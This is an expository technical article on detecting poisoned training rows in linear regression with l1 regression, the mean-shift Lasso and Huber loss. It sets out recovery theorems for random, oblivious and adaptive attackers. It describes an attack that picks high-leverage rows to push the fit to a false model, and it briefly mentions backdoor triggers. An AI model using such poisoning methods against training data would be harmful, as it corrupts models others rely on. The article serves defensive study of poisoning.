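# Finding poisoned training examples with l1 sparse-error recovery: random errors and deliberate attackers

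## The linear model with a few corrupted rows, and how an l1 fit flags them

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. An attacker may enter false ratings, swap labels, or add examples of their own. Statisticians faced a milder form of the problem long before machine learning, when a misread dial or miscopied figure left a few grossly wrong entries in a table of measurements. Some of their methods fit a model to the table and estimate an error for every row in the same calculation, assuming that nearly all of the errors are zero. A list that is mostly zeros is called "sparse". These methods keep the sum of the errors' absolute values small, and "l1" refers to that sum.

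Such a fit produces a list of suspect rows as well as a model, and for poisoning the list may be more useful. In *Provable Training Set Debugging for Linear Regression*, Zhang, Zhu and Loh (2021) describe a company that learns from its users' film ratings while a competitor pays some of those users to rate maliciously. A model that withstands the bad ratings helps for now, but in the long run the company does better to identify the hired users from their rows and stop them from rating again. How far it can trust the list depends on who made the errors and what they knew at the time. Linear regression is the place to start because these questions have exact answers there.

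### The model

A training set has n rows. Row i consists of features, a vector xᵢ of p numbers, and a response yᵢ, the number that the model should predict (in machine learning, the label). In the film example the features describe the film and the response is the rating. The model is

yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + γᵢ + εᵢ

or, with all rows stacked, y = Xβ + γ + ε. Here β is a vector of p weights, the same for every row, and xᵢᵀβ is the weighted sum of the row's features. The term εᵢ is the ordinary noise that every row carries. The remaining term, γᵢ, is the amount by which somebody or something changed the response: zero for a clean row, any number at all for a corrupted one. The whole of γ is the corruption vector. The analyst sees X and y and has to work out the rest.

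With n + p unknowns and only n equations, the equations alone can't determine β and γ. For example, setting β to zero and γ equal to y fits any data perfectly but explains nothing. Assuming that γ is sparse makes the problem solvable. Two common ways to measure sparsity are the l0 norm, ‖γ‖₀, which counts the nonzero entries, and the l1 norm, ‖γ‖₁, which adds up the absolute values of the entries. For γ = (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), the l0 norm is 1 and the l1 norm is 10.

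### From counting the errors to adding them up

Without noise, the natural approach is to find the model that leaves the fewest rows unexplained, by minimising ‖γ‖₀ subject to y = Xβ + γ. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, point out that finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general and that, to the best of their knowledge, it takes an exhaustive search over subsets. With 100 rows, 10 of them corrupted, there are about 17 trillion subsets to try; with 1,000 rows, 50 of them corrupted, there are about 10⁸⁵. Least trimmed squares, a classical robust method that fits the best k of the n rows and discards the others, has the same problem, since it involves one least-squares problem for every possible choice of k rows (*A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares*, 2009).

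Once half the rows are corrupted, even unlimited computing power would not make the search work. Candes and Tao show this with two different models, one generating half of the responses and the other generating the rest. Each model then fits half the data exactly, and nothing in the data shows which half is corrupted.

The l1 relaxation swaps the count for the sum: minimise ‖γ‖₁ subject to the same equation. Since γ must equal y − Xβ, this amounts to

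minimise over β:  Σᵢ |yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ|

which is l1 regression, also known as least absolute deviations. The function is convex, so it has no false minimum in which a solver could get stuck. It is also a linear program, one of the best-understood problems in optimisation: give each row a bound tᵢ, require −tᵢ ≤ yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ ≤ tᵢ, and minimise the sum of the bounds.

The fit minimizes the sum of absolute values instead of the sum of squares because least squares spreads a gross error over the clean rows. One error of 10 adds 100 to the sum of squares, while ten errors of 1 add only 10 in total. Both arrangements add 10 to the sum of absolute values, so spreading the error doesn't reduce that sum, and a large error can stay in its own row. The l1 relaxation does not always return the sparsest answer, though, and much of the theory is about when it does.

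Noise also makes corrupted rows harder to flag. An l1 fit with p weights typically passes exactly through p of the rows and misses all the others by a little, so nearly every row has a nonzero residual, whether or not it is corrupted. Flagging therefore requires a threshold that separates gross errors from ordinary ones.

### The mean-shift Lasso and its flagging rule

The mean-shift Lasso builds the threshold into the fit. It keeps the squared loss for ordinary noise, gives every row a shift variable of its own, and charges for the shifts by their absolute size:

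minimise over β and γ:  1/(2n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ − γᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |γᵢ|

Least squares with an l1 penalty is called the Lasso, and some papers call this version the extended Lasso. The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for each unit of shift. Zhang and colleagues study this objective with an additional term for a trusted pool, a small set of rows whose labels are known to be correct.

To see which rows end up with a shift, hold β fixed and look at one row with residual r = yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ. Its shift g has to minimise

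(r − g)²/(2n) + λ|g|

For positive g the derivative is −(r − g)/n + λ, which vanishes at g = r − nλ. That value is positive only if r is larger than nλ. By symmetry, a negative shift of r + nλ is best when r is below −nλ. In between, the best shift is exactly zero, because each unit of shift costs λ and saves at most |r|/n. So the fit flags a row exactly when its absolute residual exceeds nλ, and the estimated shift is the residual pulled towards zero by nλ. Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. (Authors who leave out the factor 1/n, as She and Owen do below, get a threshold of λ instead.)

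Substituting each row's best shift back into the objective leaves a function of β alone. A row with |r| ≤ nλ contributes r²/(2n), and a flagged row contributes λ|r| − nλ²/2, which grows only linearly in |r|. Apart from the factor 1/n, this is the Huber loss with its change from quadratic to linear at nλ, so estimating β is an ordinary Huber regression.

Because of this equivalence, an analyst could run a Huber regression, list every row whose residual exceeds the changeover point, and get the same flagged rows. The list is based on residuals, so it can be no better than the fitted β. If corrupted rows pull the fit towards themselves, their residuals shrink and those of clean rows grow.

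### Five rows

Suppose x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and y = 2x, without noise, and we change the third response from 6 to 16. The true slope is 2 and the corruption vector is (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). We fit a line through the origin, so the slope b is the only unknown.

In l1 regression, the best slope is the weighted median of the ratios y/x with weights |x|, because each term |y − bx| equals |x| · |y/x − b|, as *Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Least Absolute Deviations Regression* (Naik and Kundu, 2026) explains. Here the ratios are 2, 2, 5.33, 2, 2 and the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The four rows with ratio 2 have a combined weight of 12 out of 15, so the slope stays at 2. Row 3 has a residual of 10, and every other row has a residual of zero. Changing row 3's response to 16,000 would not change the slope, because the row's weight is 3 whatever its response.

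Least squares gives a slope of 140/55, or about 2.55. Row 3 still has the largest residual, but the four clean rows now have nonzero residuals too.

With λ = 0.2, so that nλ = 1, the mean-shift Lasso gives a slope of 2 + 3/46, about 2.065. Only row 3 has a residual larger than the threshold.

| Row | x | y | Residual, least squares | Residual, l1 regression | Residual, mean-shift Lasso | Estimated shift |
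|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −1.09 | 0 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 8.36 | 10 | 9.80 | 8.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | −2.18 | 0 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | −2.73 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |

The soft threshold lowers the estimated shift by 1 from the true 10, and the line's slight tilt towards the bad row lowers it by another 0.20. The fit still flags the bad row and no others for any nλ between 0 and 8.36. Above that range, it flags nothing and is plain least squares. As nλ approaches zero, the slope approaches that of l1 regression.

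A simple algorithm for the joint problem alternates between fitting β by least squares to y − γ and soft-thresholding the residuals to get a new γ. Starting from γ = 0, the first pass gives a slope of 2.55 and flags rows 2, 3, 4 and 5, three of them falsely. Refitting with the new γ lowers the slope to 2.39. Further rounds continue to lower it, and by the time it reaches 2.065 the false flags are gone.

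### Where the idea came from

Least absolute deviations is older than least squares. Boscovich and Simpson formulated it around 1760, and Laplace published his weighted-median solution for the slope in 1818, according to the history in *A practically efficient fixed-pivot selection algorithm and its extensible MATLAB suite* (2023). Peter Huber's loss, a compromise between squared and absolute errors, dates from 1964.

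The idea of recovering the errors themselves draws heavily on coding theory. Candès and Tao consider a message β that a sender encodes as Xβ, which has more entries than the message, and a channel that alters some of those entries arbitrarily. (They write f for β and A for X.) They prove that l1 regression recovers the message exactly if few enough entries are altered and the coding matrix is suitable. Candès and Randall (2006), in *Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming*, added small errors in every entry, such as those from rounding, and showed that decoding can be nearly as accurate as if the locations and sizes of the gross errors were known. In a coding problem, the sender can choose a matrix that makes errors easy to spot, whereas an analyst looking for poisoned examples has to work with the features already in the training set.

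She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, arrived at the mean-shift Lasso by starting from outlier tests. The textbook method for a single suspicious row is to test whether a shift variable for that row differs from zero. With several outliers, this test can fail because the outliers hide one another (masking) or make clean rows look bad (swamping). She and Owen therefore gave all n rows a shift at once, as Gannaz, and McCann and Welsch, had done a few years earlier, and penalised the shifts. The l1 penalty did not cure masking and swamping when the outlying rows had high leverage, meaning that their extreme features gave them a strong influence on the fit, so She and Owen recommended nonconvex penalties instead.

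### Accurate model, clean list, exact list

An analyst may want any of three results from such a fit, and a theorem that guarantees one may not guarantee the others. The first is an accurate model, meaning that the estimated β is close to the true one, whichever rows are flagged. The other two concern the list of flagged rows, and Zhang and colleagues define both. In subset support recovery, every flagged row is corrupted, though the list may miss some corrupted rows. In exact support recovery, the flagged rows are exactly the corrupted rows.

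Without noise, anyone who knows β exactly can subtract Xβ from y and read off γ, so the distinction between estimating β and finding the corrupted rows hardly matters. With noise, even an analyst who knows β exactly can misclassify rows. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and there are 10,000 clean rows. A threshold of 3 on the absolute residual then flags about 27 of them, and it misses a corrupted row with a shift of 2 about 84% of the time. Raising the threshold to 4.5 flags almost no clean rows but misses more than 99% of such corrupted rows. A better estimate of β would not help, because the residuals of clean and corrupted rows overlap. She and Owen make this point when they call outlier identification and robust regression "closely related but not quite identical problems". Getting from the corrupted rows to β is easier, because an analyst with the exact list can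 delete those rows and refit.

Subset recovery has its own weakness, since an empty list satisfies it. The film company would like exact recovery, which has the most demanding conditions, including that every corruption be clearly larger than the noise.

### Attackers in order of strength

What an attacker can achieve depends on how each row affects the fit. With one feature, the Huber slope satisfies Σᵢ xᵢcᵢ = 0, where cᵢ is the residual of row i clipped to [−nλ, nλ]. In the five-row example, row 3 contributes 3 × 1 = 3 to this sum and pulls the slope up, while the four clean rows together contribute −3. Clipping limits the effect of an error's size, but its sign, the row it falls on, and the size of x in that row still matter. The usual models of corruption differ in how many of these the attacker controls.

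With random corruption, no attacker controls the errors. Chance determines which rows are corrupted and often the signs of the errors. *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (Mukhoty, Dey and Kar, 2022) gives the example of camera sensor pixels that misfire with a certain probability. Some errors pull the slope up and others pull it down, so in a large dataset most of their effect cancels.

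Independent corruption allows errors of any size and pattern, even all positive and enormous, as long as they are chosen without regard to the features. D'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, call this corruption oblivious and model it as an arbitrary vector fixed before the features are drawn. Because the errors can't be tailored to the features, they can't make the corrupted rows follow a second linear model, which is what makes recovery impossible when half the rows are corrupted. This is why some theorems for independent errors hold even when most rows are corrupted.

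Mukhoty and colleagues use "oblivious" for a weaker attacker, who draws the false responses from a distribution fixed in advance. Overwriting a response is not quite the same as adding an independent error to it, because the change is the new value minus the old one, and the old one depends on the features. So even a dataset whose labels somebody has replaced at random falls somewhat outside the independent model.

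An adaptive attacker sees the data and the method before corrupting any rows. An attacker who can change only the responses can pick rows with large features and choose the sign of each error so that they all push the slope in the same direction. Mukhoty and colleagues also describe a partially adaptive attacker, who cannot choose which rows are compromised but has full knowledge when choosing the false responses. In their example, an attacker cannot force malware onto a machine of their choice but can freely manipulate the data from machines already infected.

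The choice of which rows are corrupted matters a good deal. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) proves that, without assumptions on how the features are distributed, an attacker who picks which responses to corrupt can force any algorithm to have an error proportional to the corrupted share, however small the noise. For Gaussian features, *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression* (Karmalkar and Price, 2019) shows that l1 regression withstands corruption of up to about 23.9% of the responses. This guarantee covers the recovered model but not the list of corrupted rows.

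The strongest attacker rewrites whole rows, including the features. The model equation still holds, since γᵢ can absorb any gap between the new response and the new features. But the attacker now controls part of X, and a single row with a large enough x can outweigh all the others. Karmalkar and Price state that l1 regression is not robust to this. Many poisoning attacks on modern systems are of this kind, including backdoors, where the poisoned examples carry a trigger in their features and the trained model misbehaves only when the trigger appears.

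*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that when attackers can corrupt whole samples, an adaptive attacker, who sees the data first, is no more powerful than an oblivious one, who does not. The result does not carry over to regression where only the responses are corrupted. An oblivious attacker who writes entire rows can still choose x and y together so that they lie on a false line, but one who only adds errors to the responses cannot match those errors to features it has not seen.

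## Theorems for errors placed at random or without regard to the features

If errors are placed without regard to the features, their effects on the fit mostly cancel, so l1 regression can in theory recover the exact model even when most of the responses are wrong. The proofs show that the clean rows outweigh the effect that remains.

### The dual certificate

Take the model without noise, y = Xβ + γ, and move the fit from the true β to β + h. The absolute residual of a clean row grows from zero to |xᵢᵀh|. The absolute residual of a corrupted row may shrink, but by no more than sign(γᵢ) · xᵢᵀh. So the true β is the unique best fit if, for every nonzero h,

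Σ (corrupted rows) sign(γᵢ) xᵢᵀh  <  Σ (clean rows) |xᵢᵀh|

There are infinitely many directions h to check. A dual certificate covers all of them at once. It is a vector z, with one entry per row, such that

- Xᵀz = 0,
- zᵢ = sign(γᵢ) on every corrupted row,
- |zᵢ| < 1 on every clean row.

Since Xᵀz = 0, the left side of the inequality equals minus the sum of zᵢxᵢᵀh over the clean rows. This is less than the right side because every |zᵢ| there is below 1, provided the clean rows are enough to determine β on their own. So if z exists, l1 regression returns β and γ exactly. The certificate is a tool for proofs, because an analyst could not write it down without already knowing which rows are corrupted. Nguyen and Tran (2011), in *Exact recoverability from dense corrupted observations via L1 minimization*, use a version for problems that also put an l1 penalty on β. Without that penalty, their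 condition reduces to Xᵀz = 0.

Whether a certificate exists does not depend on the size of the errors. In the five-row example, x runs from 1 to 5 and only row 3 has an error, which is positive. Setting z₃ = 1 and every other entry to −1/4 gives a certificate, because 3 − (1 + 2 + 4 + 5)/4 = 0. If rows 4 and 5 both have positive errors instead, they contribute 9, but the three clean rows can offset less than 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so no certificate exists. If row 4 has a positive error and row 5 a negative one, they contribute only −1, and entries of 1/6 on the clean rows bring the sum back to zero.

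### What chance contributes

The usual way to build z is to fix its entries on the corrupted rows, then choose the entries on the clean rows with the smallest l2 norm that makes Xᵀz zero. The last step is to check that every clean-row entry is below 1 in absolute value.

Suppose 10,000 rows have 10 features drawn from a standard Gaussian, and 8,000 of the rows have errors with random signs. For each feature, the signed sum over the corrupted rows is typically about √8,000, or 89. To offset all ten sums, the certificate needs entries on the 2,000 clean rows with an average size of about 0.14. The largest is about 0.5, which is below the limit of 1, so a certificate exists even though 80% of the responses are wrong.

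If the corrupted rows stay the same but an attacker gives each error the same sign as its row's first feature, the signed sum for that feature rises to about 6,400. The clean rows can offset at most about 1,600, so there is no certificate and the fit moves away from β. An attacker who can also choose the rows needs to corrupt far fewer of them.

### Exact recovery with nearly all responses wrong

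The first theorem to allow a corrupted share close to 100% came from research on face recognition. In *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization*, Wright and Ma (2008) treat each pixel of a new photograph as a row and each known photograph as a column. The weights in β combine the known faces to form the new one, and γ holds the errors in the pixels covered by a hat or glasses. They minimise ‖β‖₁ + ‖γ‖₁ subject to y = Xβ + γ. For any corrupted share below 100%, the probability of recovering both β and γ exactly approaches 1 as the number of rows grows.

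The theorem's assumptions are narrow, and few training sets meet them. The places and signs of the errors must be random. Each column must be a common average plus a small Gaussian deviation, which is roughly true of photographs of faces. The weights can't be negative, and as the problem grows, the number of nonzero weights must approach zero as a share of the number of rows. Wright and Ma explain that some restriction on this number is unavoidable, since recovering β takes at least as many clean rows as there are nonzero weights. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it doesn't give the number of rows needed for a given corrupted share.

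The proof starts from the least-squares certificate, which usually exceeds the allowed bound in only a few entries. In a simulated example with 3,000 rows, 65% of them corrupted, 39 entries were too large, and five rounds of correction brought them all within the bound. The method Wright and Ma study recognised people almost perfectly in real photographs with up to 60% of the pixels randomly corrupted.

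Nguyen and Tran replace the bunched columns with rows sampled at random from an orthogonal matrix, such as a Fourier matrix. They too recover β and γ exactly. The number of rows they need is proportional to k, the number of nonzero weights, up to squared logarithms, and also depends on how evenly the matrix spreads its entries. In the worst case, which is an extreme form of leverage, each weight affects only one row, and a single gross error there destroys all information about that weight.

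Their theorem requires the errors' locations to be random but allows arbitrary signs. Suppose the fit succeeds when errors with random signs occur in each row at rate 2ρ. For any prescribed sign pattern, about half of these errors match it by chance. The fit still succeeds when the others are removed, which leaves errors with the prescribed signs at rate ρ.

Since 2ρ can't exceed 1, this argument only works when at most half the rows are corrupted. Nguyen and Tran state their theorem for shares up to about 90%, but a guarantee that high can't hold for every sign pattern if the model has an intercept (a feature that equals 1 in every row). Suppose somebody adds 2 to a random 60% of the responses. The l1 fit raises the intercept by 2, which makes those rows fit perfectly and leaves every clean row with a residual of −2. All the other weights are correct, yet the fit flags exactly the clean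 rows. Paid raters who all push in the same direction could produce this kind of error.

### Independent errors, whatever their pattern

When the features average zero and there is no intercept, the places and signs of the errors need only be independent of the features, and don't have to be random. Gao and Lafferty (2020) prove this in *Model Repair* for plain l1 regression without noise. They wanted to repair a trained model whose stored weights had been damaged, so in their application the responses are the damaged weights.

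Independence enters the proof in one line. At the true β, the average slope of the l1 loss is, apart from its sign,

E[sign(γ) x] = E[sign(γ)] · E[x] = 0

The first equality holds because γ and x are independent, and the second because the features average zero. The slope is therefore zero even if all the errors are positive. An adaptive attacker makes sign(γ) depend on x, so the expectation no longer splits into a product. For an intercept, E[x] is 1 instead of 0, which is why the example above fails. The product for the intercept is still zero if the errors are positive as often as they are negative.

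In a finite dataset the slope is only close to zero, and the clean rows have to outweigh its deviation from zero. If α is the share of clean rows, Gao and Lafferty's condition is roughly n > p/α², up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, so α can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. Without noise, the result also covers γ.

### Adding noise: an accurate model but no list

With ordinary noise, the natural aim is consistency, which means that the error in β tends to zero as rows are added. D'Orsi and colleagues prove that Huber regression, which gives the same β as the mean-shift Lasso, is consistent. They treat the noise and corruption in each row as a single error and assume only that a share α of these errors lies between −1 and 1.

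Their example with one Gaussian feature shows why so few good rows are enough. Dividing each response by its feature gives a ratio yᵢ/xᵢ that equals β plus the row's error divided by xᵢ. Since xᵢ is equally likely to be positive or negative, the error is as likely to push the ratio above β as below it. Even if 99% of the errors are plus a million, about half of the bad ratios are far above β and half are far below, so the median falls among the clean ratios.

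We can also see from this picture how many rows the method needs. With n rows, the numbers of ratios above and below β typically differ by about √n, so the median lies roughly that many ratios away from β. Only the αn clean ratios are close to β, so the median misses β by about √n/(αn), or 1/(α√n). With a million rows, the imbalance is about 1,000. If 1% of the rows are clean, the median typically stays among their 10,000 ratios, but if only 0.1% are clean, it can easily end up among the bad ones.

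For p Gaussian features, the theorem requires n to be at least a constant times p/α², and the squared error in β is then of order p/(α²n). The proof bounds the error in β by dividing the slope of the Huber loss at the true β by the curvature of the loss. The slope is about √(p/n) however large the errors are, because the loss clips each residual and the independence of errors and features makes the clipped residuals' contributions cancel on average. The curvature is proportional to α because only rows with small errors contribute to it. The error in β is therefore of order √(p/n)/α before squaring. An analyst who knew which rows were clean could run least squares on those αn rows and get a squared error of order p/(αn). Without that knowledge, the squared error is larger by a factor of 1/α.

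D'Orsi and colleagues report that Tsakonas and co-authors' 2014 analysis of the same estimator needed about p²/α² rows. The 2014 proof established the curvature only within a distance of 1/√p from the true β, while D'Orsi and colleagues establish it within a fixed distance. They also extend the result to non-Gaussian features when the errors are independent and symmetric around zero. The features must then be "well-spread", meaning that no weighted combination of them is concentrated on a few rows. Any method needs a weaker form of this condition, because if a feature is nonzero in only a handful of rows and all of those are corrupted, its weight can't be recovered from the data. For models in which few weights are nonzero, *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) adds a penalty on the weights to the Huber loss.

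A faster alternative fits least squares, discards the rows with large residuals, and repeats. A fixed discarding rule can leave the procedure stuck on a bad set of rows when there are many outliers. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by adapting the threshold and adding randomness to it. The method runs in nearly linear time and stays consistent when the corrupted share of the rows is up to 1 − c/log log n, where n is the number of rows and c is a constant. This limit rises extremely slowly with n. If c were 1, it would be about 62% for a million rows and 67% for a billion.

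Suggala and colleagues mention click fraud and ratings fraud as applications, but assuming that errors are independent of the features is a strong assumption in both cases. For example, a competitor who pays people to give particular films low ratings chooses the errors based on the features.

Neither theorem covers the list of corrupted rows that Huber regression and the discarding method each produce. In d'Orsi and colleagues' model, there isn't even a clear list to recover, because a row with an error of 0.9 counts as clean and one with an error of 1.1 counts as corrupted.

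### Naming the rows despite the noise

*Robust Lasso with missing and grossly corrupted observations* (Nguyen and Tran, 2011) studies the mean-shift Lasso with a second l1 penalty, on β. For Gaussian features and Gaussian noise, it gives conditions under which the fit identifies exactly the corrupted rows and the nonzero weights, all with the correct signs. The corrupted share may be arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem as stated places no condition on the positions or signs of the errors, so its randomness comes from the features and the noise.

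The guarantee covers only corruptions that are large enough. With the prescribed penalty, the fit flags a row only if its residual exceeds 4σ√(log n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For 10,000 rows that is about 12σ, while the largest of 10,000 noise terms is usually only about 4σ. Every corruption must also exceed a bound that includes the error in the fitted β and has unspecified constants.

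Identifying the corrupted rows also takes more data than estimating β. If k weights are nonzero and a fixed share of the rows is corrupted, Nguyen and Tran need on the order of k log p rows for an accurate estimate and k log p · log n for the exact list of corrupted rows. With 10,000 rows, the extra factor of log n is about 9. They also prove that below a limit of order k log p · log n rows, no choice of the two penalties gives the right rows and weights with high probability, so the extra factor isn't just a weakness of their argument.

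### What efficient algorithms can reach

With noise, d'Orsi and colleagues' rate is the best possible up to constants, so no method could manage with substantially less data than the p/α² in these results. Without noise, a method with unlimited computing time could manage with about p/α rows. That is enough to include more than p clean rows, and with Gaussian features only the true β fits more than p rows exactly, so an exhaustive search over subsets of rows would find it.

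Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, give evidence that no efficient method can match this. They consider statistical query algorithms, a broad family whose queries return approximate averages over the data, never individual rows. They prove that any such algorithm needs either more queries than any polynomial in p or at least one average as precise as a sample of about √p/α² rows would give.

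In the hard case, the errors are all multiples of a small spacing, roughly α, and follow a bell curve, so the error is exactly zero in a fraction of about α of the rows. Under any coarse average, these errors look like ordinary Gaussian noise, in which no row is exactly clean. An algorithm that works with averages therefore has trouble using the clean rows.

For 100 features, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the row counts are:

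| Clean share α | Enough with unlimited computing, p/α | Enough for known efficient methods, p/α² | Lower bound for efficient query algorithms, √p/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 400 | 40 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

The lower bound matches known methods in its dependence on α but not in its dependence on p. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that efficient algorithms need p/α² rows. Proving this would require a different hard case, because about √p/α² rows are enough to solve this one efficiently. The bound doesn't rule out efficient algorithms outside the query model. Within the model, no efficient method can improve on the 1/α² dependence that l1 regression already achieves, except by logarithmic factors. Since the setting has no noise, this limit applies to finding the corrupted rows as well as to estimating β.

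## Theorems for an attacker who changes only the labels

An attacker who sees the features can choose each error to suit the features in its row, so the effects of the errors add up instead of cancelling. L1 regression can then no longer recover the model when nearly all the responses are corrupted. With Gaussian features and no noise, it still recovers the model exactly if the attacker changes fewer than about 23.9% of the responses.

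### Two false responses out of five

In the five-row example, x runs from 1 to 5 and every clean response is 2x. Suppose an attacker sets two of the responses to 0. The ratio y/x is then 0 in those two rows and 2 in the other three. The l1 slope is the median of these ratios weighted by x. The weights sum to 15, so the slope drops to 0 only if the two altered rows have a combined weight of more than 7.5.

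Of the ten possible pairs, only rows 3 and 5 (weight 8) and rows 4 and 5 (weight 9) are heavy enough to break the fit. A randomly chosen pair breaks it one time in five, while an attacker who looks at x first breaks it every time. If the attacker sets the responses in rows 4 and 5 to 0, the fitted slope is 0, which matches both false responses exactly and leaves residuals of 2, 4 and 6 on the clean rows. A list of large residuals would then contain the three clean rows and neither of the false ones.

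The attacker can also use values other than 0. For example, responses of 28 and 35 in rows 4 and 5 would give a slope of 7. No single row can do this, because the heaviest one weighs 5. The outcome depends on the attacker's share of the total weight. This is also true with many features, but a row's weight then depends on the direction in which the attacker wants to move the fit.

### Why a smaller share cannot move the fit

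Suppose the l1 fit is β + h instead of β. As in the argument for the dual certificate, each clean row's absolute residual then grows from zero to |xᵢᵀh|, while a corrupted row's shrinks by at most |xᵢᵀh|. Since the fit minimises the sum, the total growth can't exceed the total shrinkage:

Σ (clean rows) |xᵢᵀh|  ≤  Σ (corrupted rows) |xᵢᵀh|

So the fit can be off by h only if the corrupted rows account for at least half of the sum of |xᵢᵀh| over all rows. This condition doesn't involve the sizes or signs of the errors, because the inequality covers the worst case.

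For a given h, the attacker does best to corrupt the rows where |xᵢᵀh| is largest. Karmalkar and Price calculate how many rows the attacker needs to corrupt when the features are standard Gaussian. The values xᵢᵀh then follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation ‖h‖, whatever the direction of h. Dividing by ‖h‖ gives a standard Gaussian z, and the problem is to find what fraction of the rows, starting with the largest |z|, accounts for half the sum of all the |z| values.

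If φ is the Gaussian density, the values of |z| above a cutoff t contribute

2 ∫ₜ^∞ z φ(z) dz = 2φ(t)

to the average, and all values together contribute 2φ(0). The ratio of the two is exp(−t²/2), which equals one half at t = √(2 log 2), or about 1.18. The share of rows beyond that cutoff is

2(1 − Φ(√(2 log 2))) ≈ 0.239

where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. In other words, the most extreme 24% of the rows weigh as much as the other 76%. An attacker with a smaller share can't reach half the weight in any direction, so h has to be zero.

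The bound must hold in every direction at once for a dataset with finitely many rows. The proof uses a fine grid of directions, shows that the bound fails in each one with exponentially small probability, and extends the bound to the directions in between. Karmalkar and Price need a number of rows proportional to p/g², where g is the gap between the corrupted share and 0.239.

Dwork, McSherry and Talwar found the same threshold twelve years earlier, in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (2007), while studying databases that protect privacy by giving some false answers. They showed that if 76.1% of the answers to random weighted-sum questions are reasonably accurate, l1 regression can reconstruct nearly the whole database, even if the other answers are arbitrary. Their proof uses roughly 2π/g³ rows per feature, or about 2,300 at 10% corruption and 100,000 at 20%.

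With high probability over the draw of the features X, the guarantee holds for every β and every allowed corruption simultaneously. Knowing X, β and the method therefore doesn't help the attacker. Theorems for independent errors are weaker. For any one corruption vector, recovery works for most draws of X, but an attacker who sees X could pick a vector that fails on that draw. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) describes the general difference between oblivious and adaptive attackers as a swap in the order of "for all" and "with high probability".

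### The matching attack

Above the threshold, the attacker can make the l1 fit return any model they choose. In the attack Dwork and colleagues describe, the attacker picks a false model β′, computes xᵢᵀ(β′ − β) for every row, and replaces the response with xᵢᵀβ′ in the rows where this difference is largest in absolute value. If those rows make up more than 23.9% of the data, their absolute differences add up to more than half the total, and the l1 fit returns β′. As with the five rows, the false responses then fit perfectly and only clean rows have residuals.

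Karmalkar and Price tried the attack on 1,000 rows with one feature and a true slope of 100, setting the largest responses to 0. L1 regression stopped recovering the slope when 23.9% of the responses were corrupted, as predicted. An algorithm built on robust estimates of averages, which also has guarantees against corrupted features, failed at the same percentage.

Earlier experiments had given better results. David Donoho had found that recovery worked with nearly 30% of the entries wrong when there were twice as many rows as unknowns, and Candès and co-authors reached 35% with four times as many. Dwork and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because neither experiment used errors chosen after looking at X. For the same reason, testing a poison detector on randomly flipped labels may overstate how well it would work against an attacker who looks at X before choosing which labels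 to change.

### Choosing the rows matters more than choosing the errors

If the positions of the errors are fixed before X is drawn, the threshold rises to one half, even when the attacker sees everything before choosing the false values. This is also a result of Dwork and colleagues. It holds because rows picked without regard to the features have only their proportional share of the weight, so 40% of the rows have about 40% of it. Mukhoty and colleagues' partially adaptive attacker is restricted in this way. If the errors are random and symmetric around zero, the threshold rises to nearly 100%.

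The film company in the opening example faces an intermediate case, because a competitor who pays raters can choose which films they rate and what ratings they give, but can only use accounts available for hire.

### How the threshold depends on the features

The figure of 23.9% belongs to Gaussian features. Correlations between them don't change it, because xᵀh still follows a bell curve, but other distributions concentrate the weight on more or fewer rows. With a single feature, the same calculation gives:

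| Distribution of the feature | Share of rows that holds half the weight |
|---|---|
| Always +1 or −1 | 50% |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 29.3% |
| Gaussian | 23.9% |
| Laplace (heavier tails than the Gaussian) | 18.7% |

One row with an extreme enough feature can hold half the weight, and then a single false response can make recovery fail. So the analyst can't rely on any one percentage of false responses being safe for every dataset.

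With several features, the attacker also chooses the direction of the error in the weights. For features that are all +1 or −1, Dwork and colleagues prove that a positive threshold exists but is lower than for Gaussian features. For example, suppose a false model differs from the true one by the same amount in six weights. The two models' predictions then differ in proportion to a sum of six random signs, which is ±6 in 1/32 of the rows, ±4 in 6/32, ±2 in 15/32 and zero in the rest. The rows with ±6 and ±4 are only 7/32 (21.9%) of the data but account for exactly half of the sums' total absolute value. If the false model differs by similar amounts in very many weights, the sum is close to Gaussian and the threshold rises to about 23.9%. An attacker who corrupts a fraction of the labels between the two thresholds can therefore make the fit badly wrong only in a limited number of weights.

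### Other losses and other algorithms

An attacker's rows contribute heavily to the l1 loss because |xᵀh| is large in them, so a loss that grows more slowly reduces their share. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *The Limits of Error Correction with l_p Decoding*, replace the absolute residual with its p-th power, where p is between 0 and 1 (p here is not the number of features). For Gaussian features, the threshold rises from 23.9% at p = 1 to about 34% at p = 1/2. It approaches 50% as p goes to zero, where the loss counts the rows that don't fit.

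This loss is no longer convex, and Karmalkar and Price note that minimising it seems to be NP-hard in general, and hard even to approximate. In experiments cited by Wang and colleagues, finding a local minimum was enough to beat l1 regression, but the theorem covers only the global minimum.

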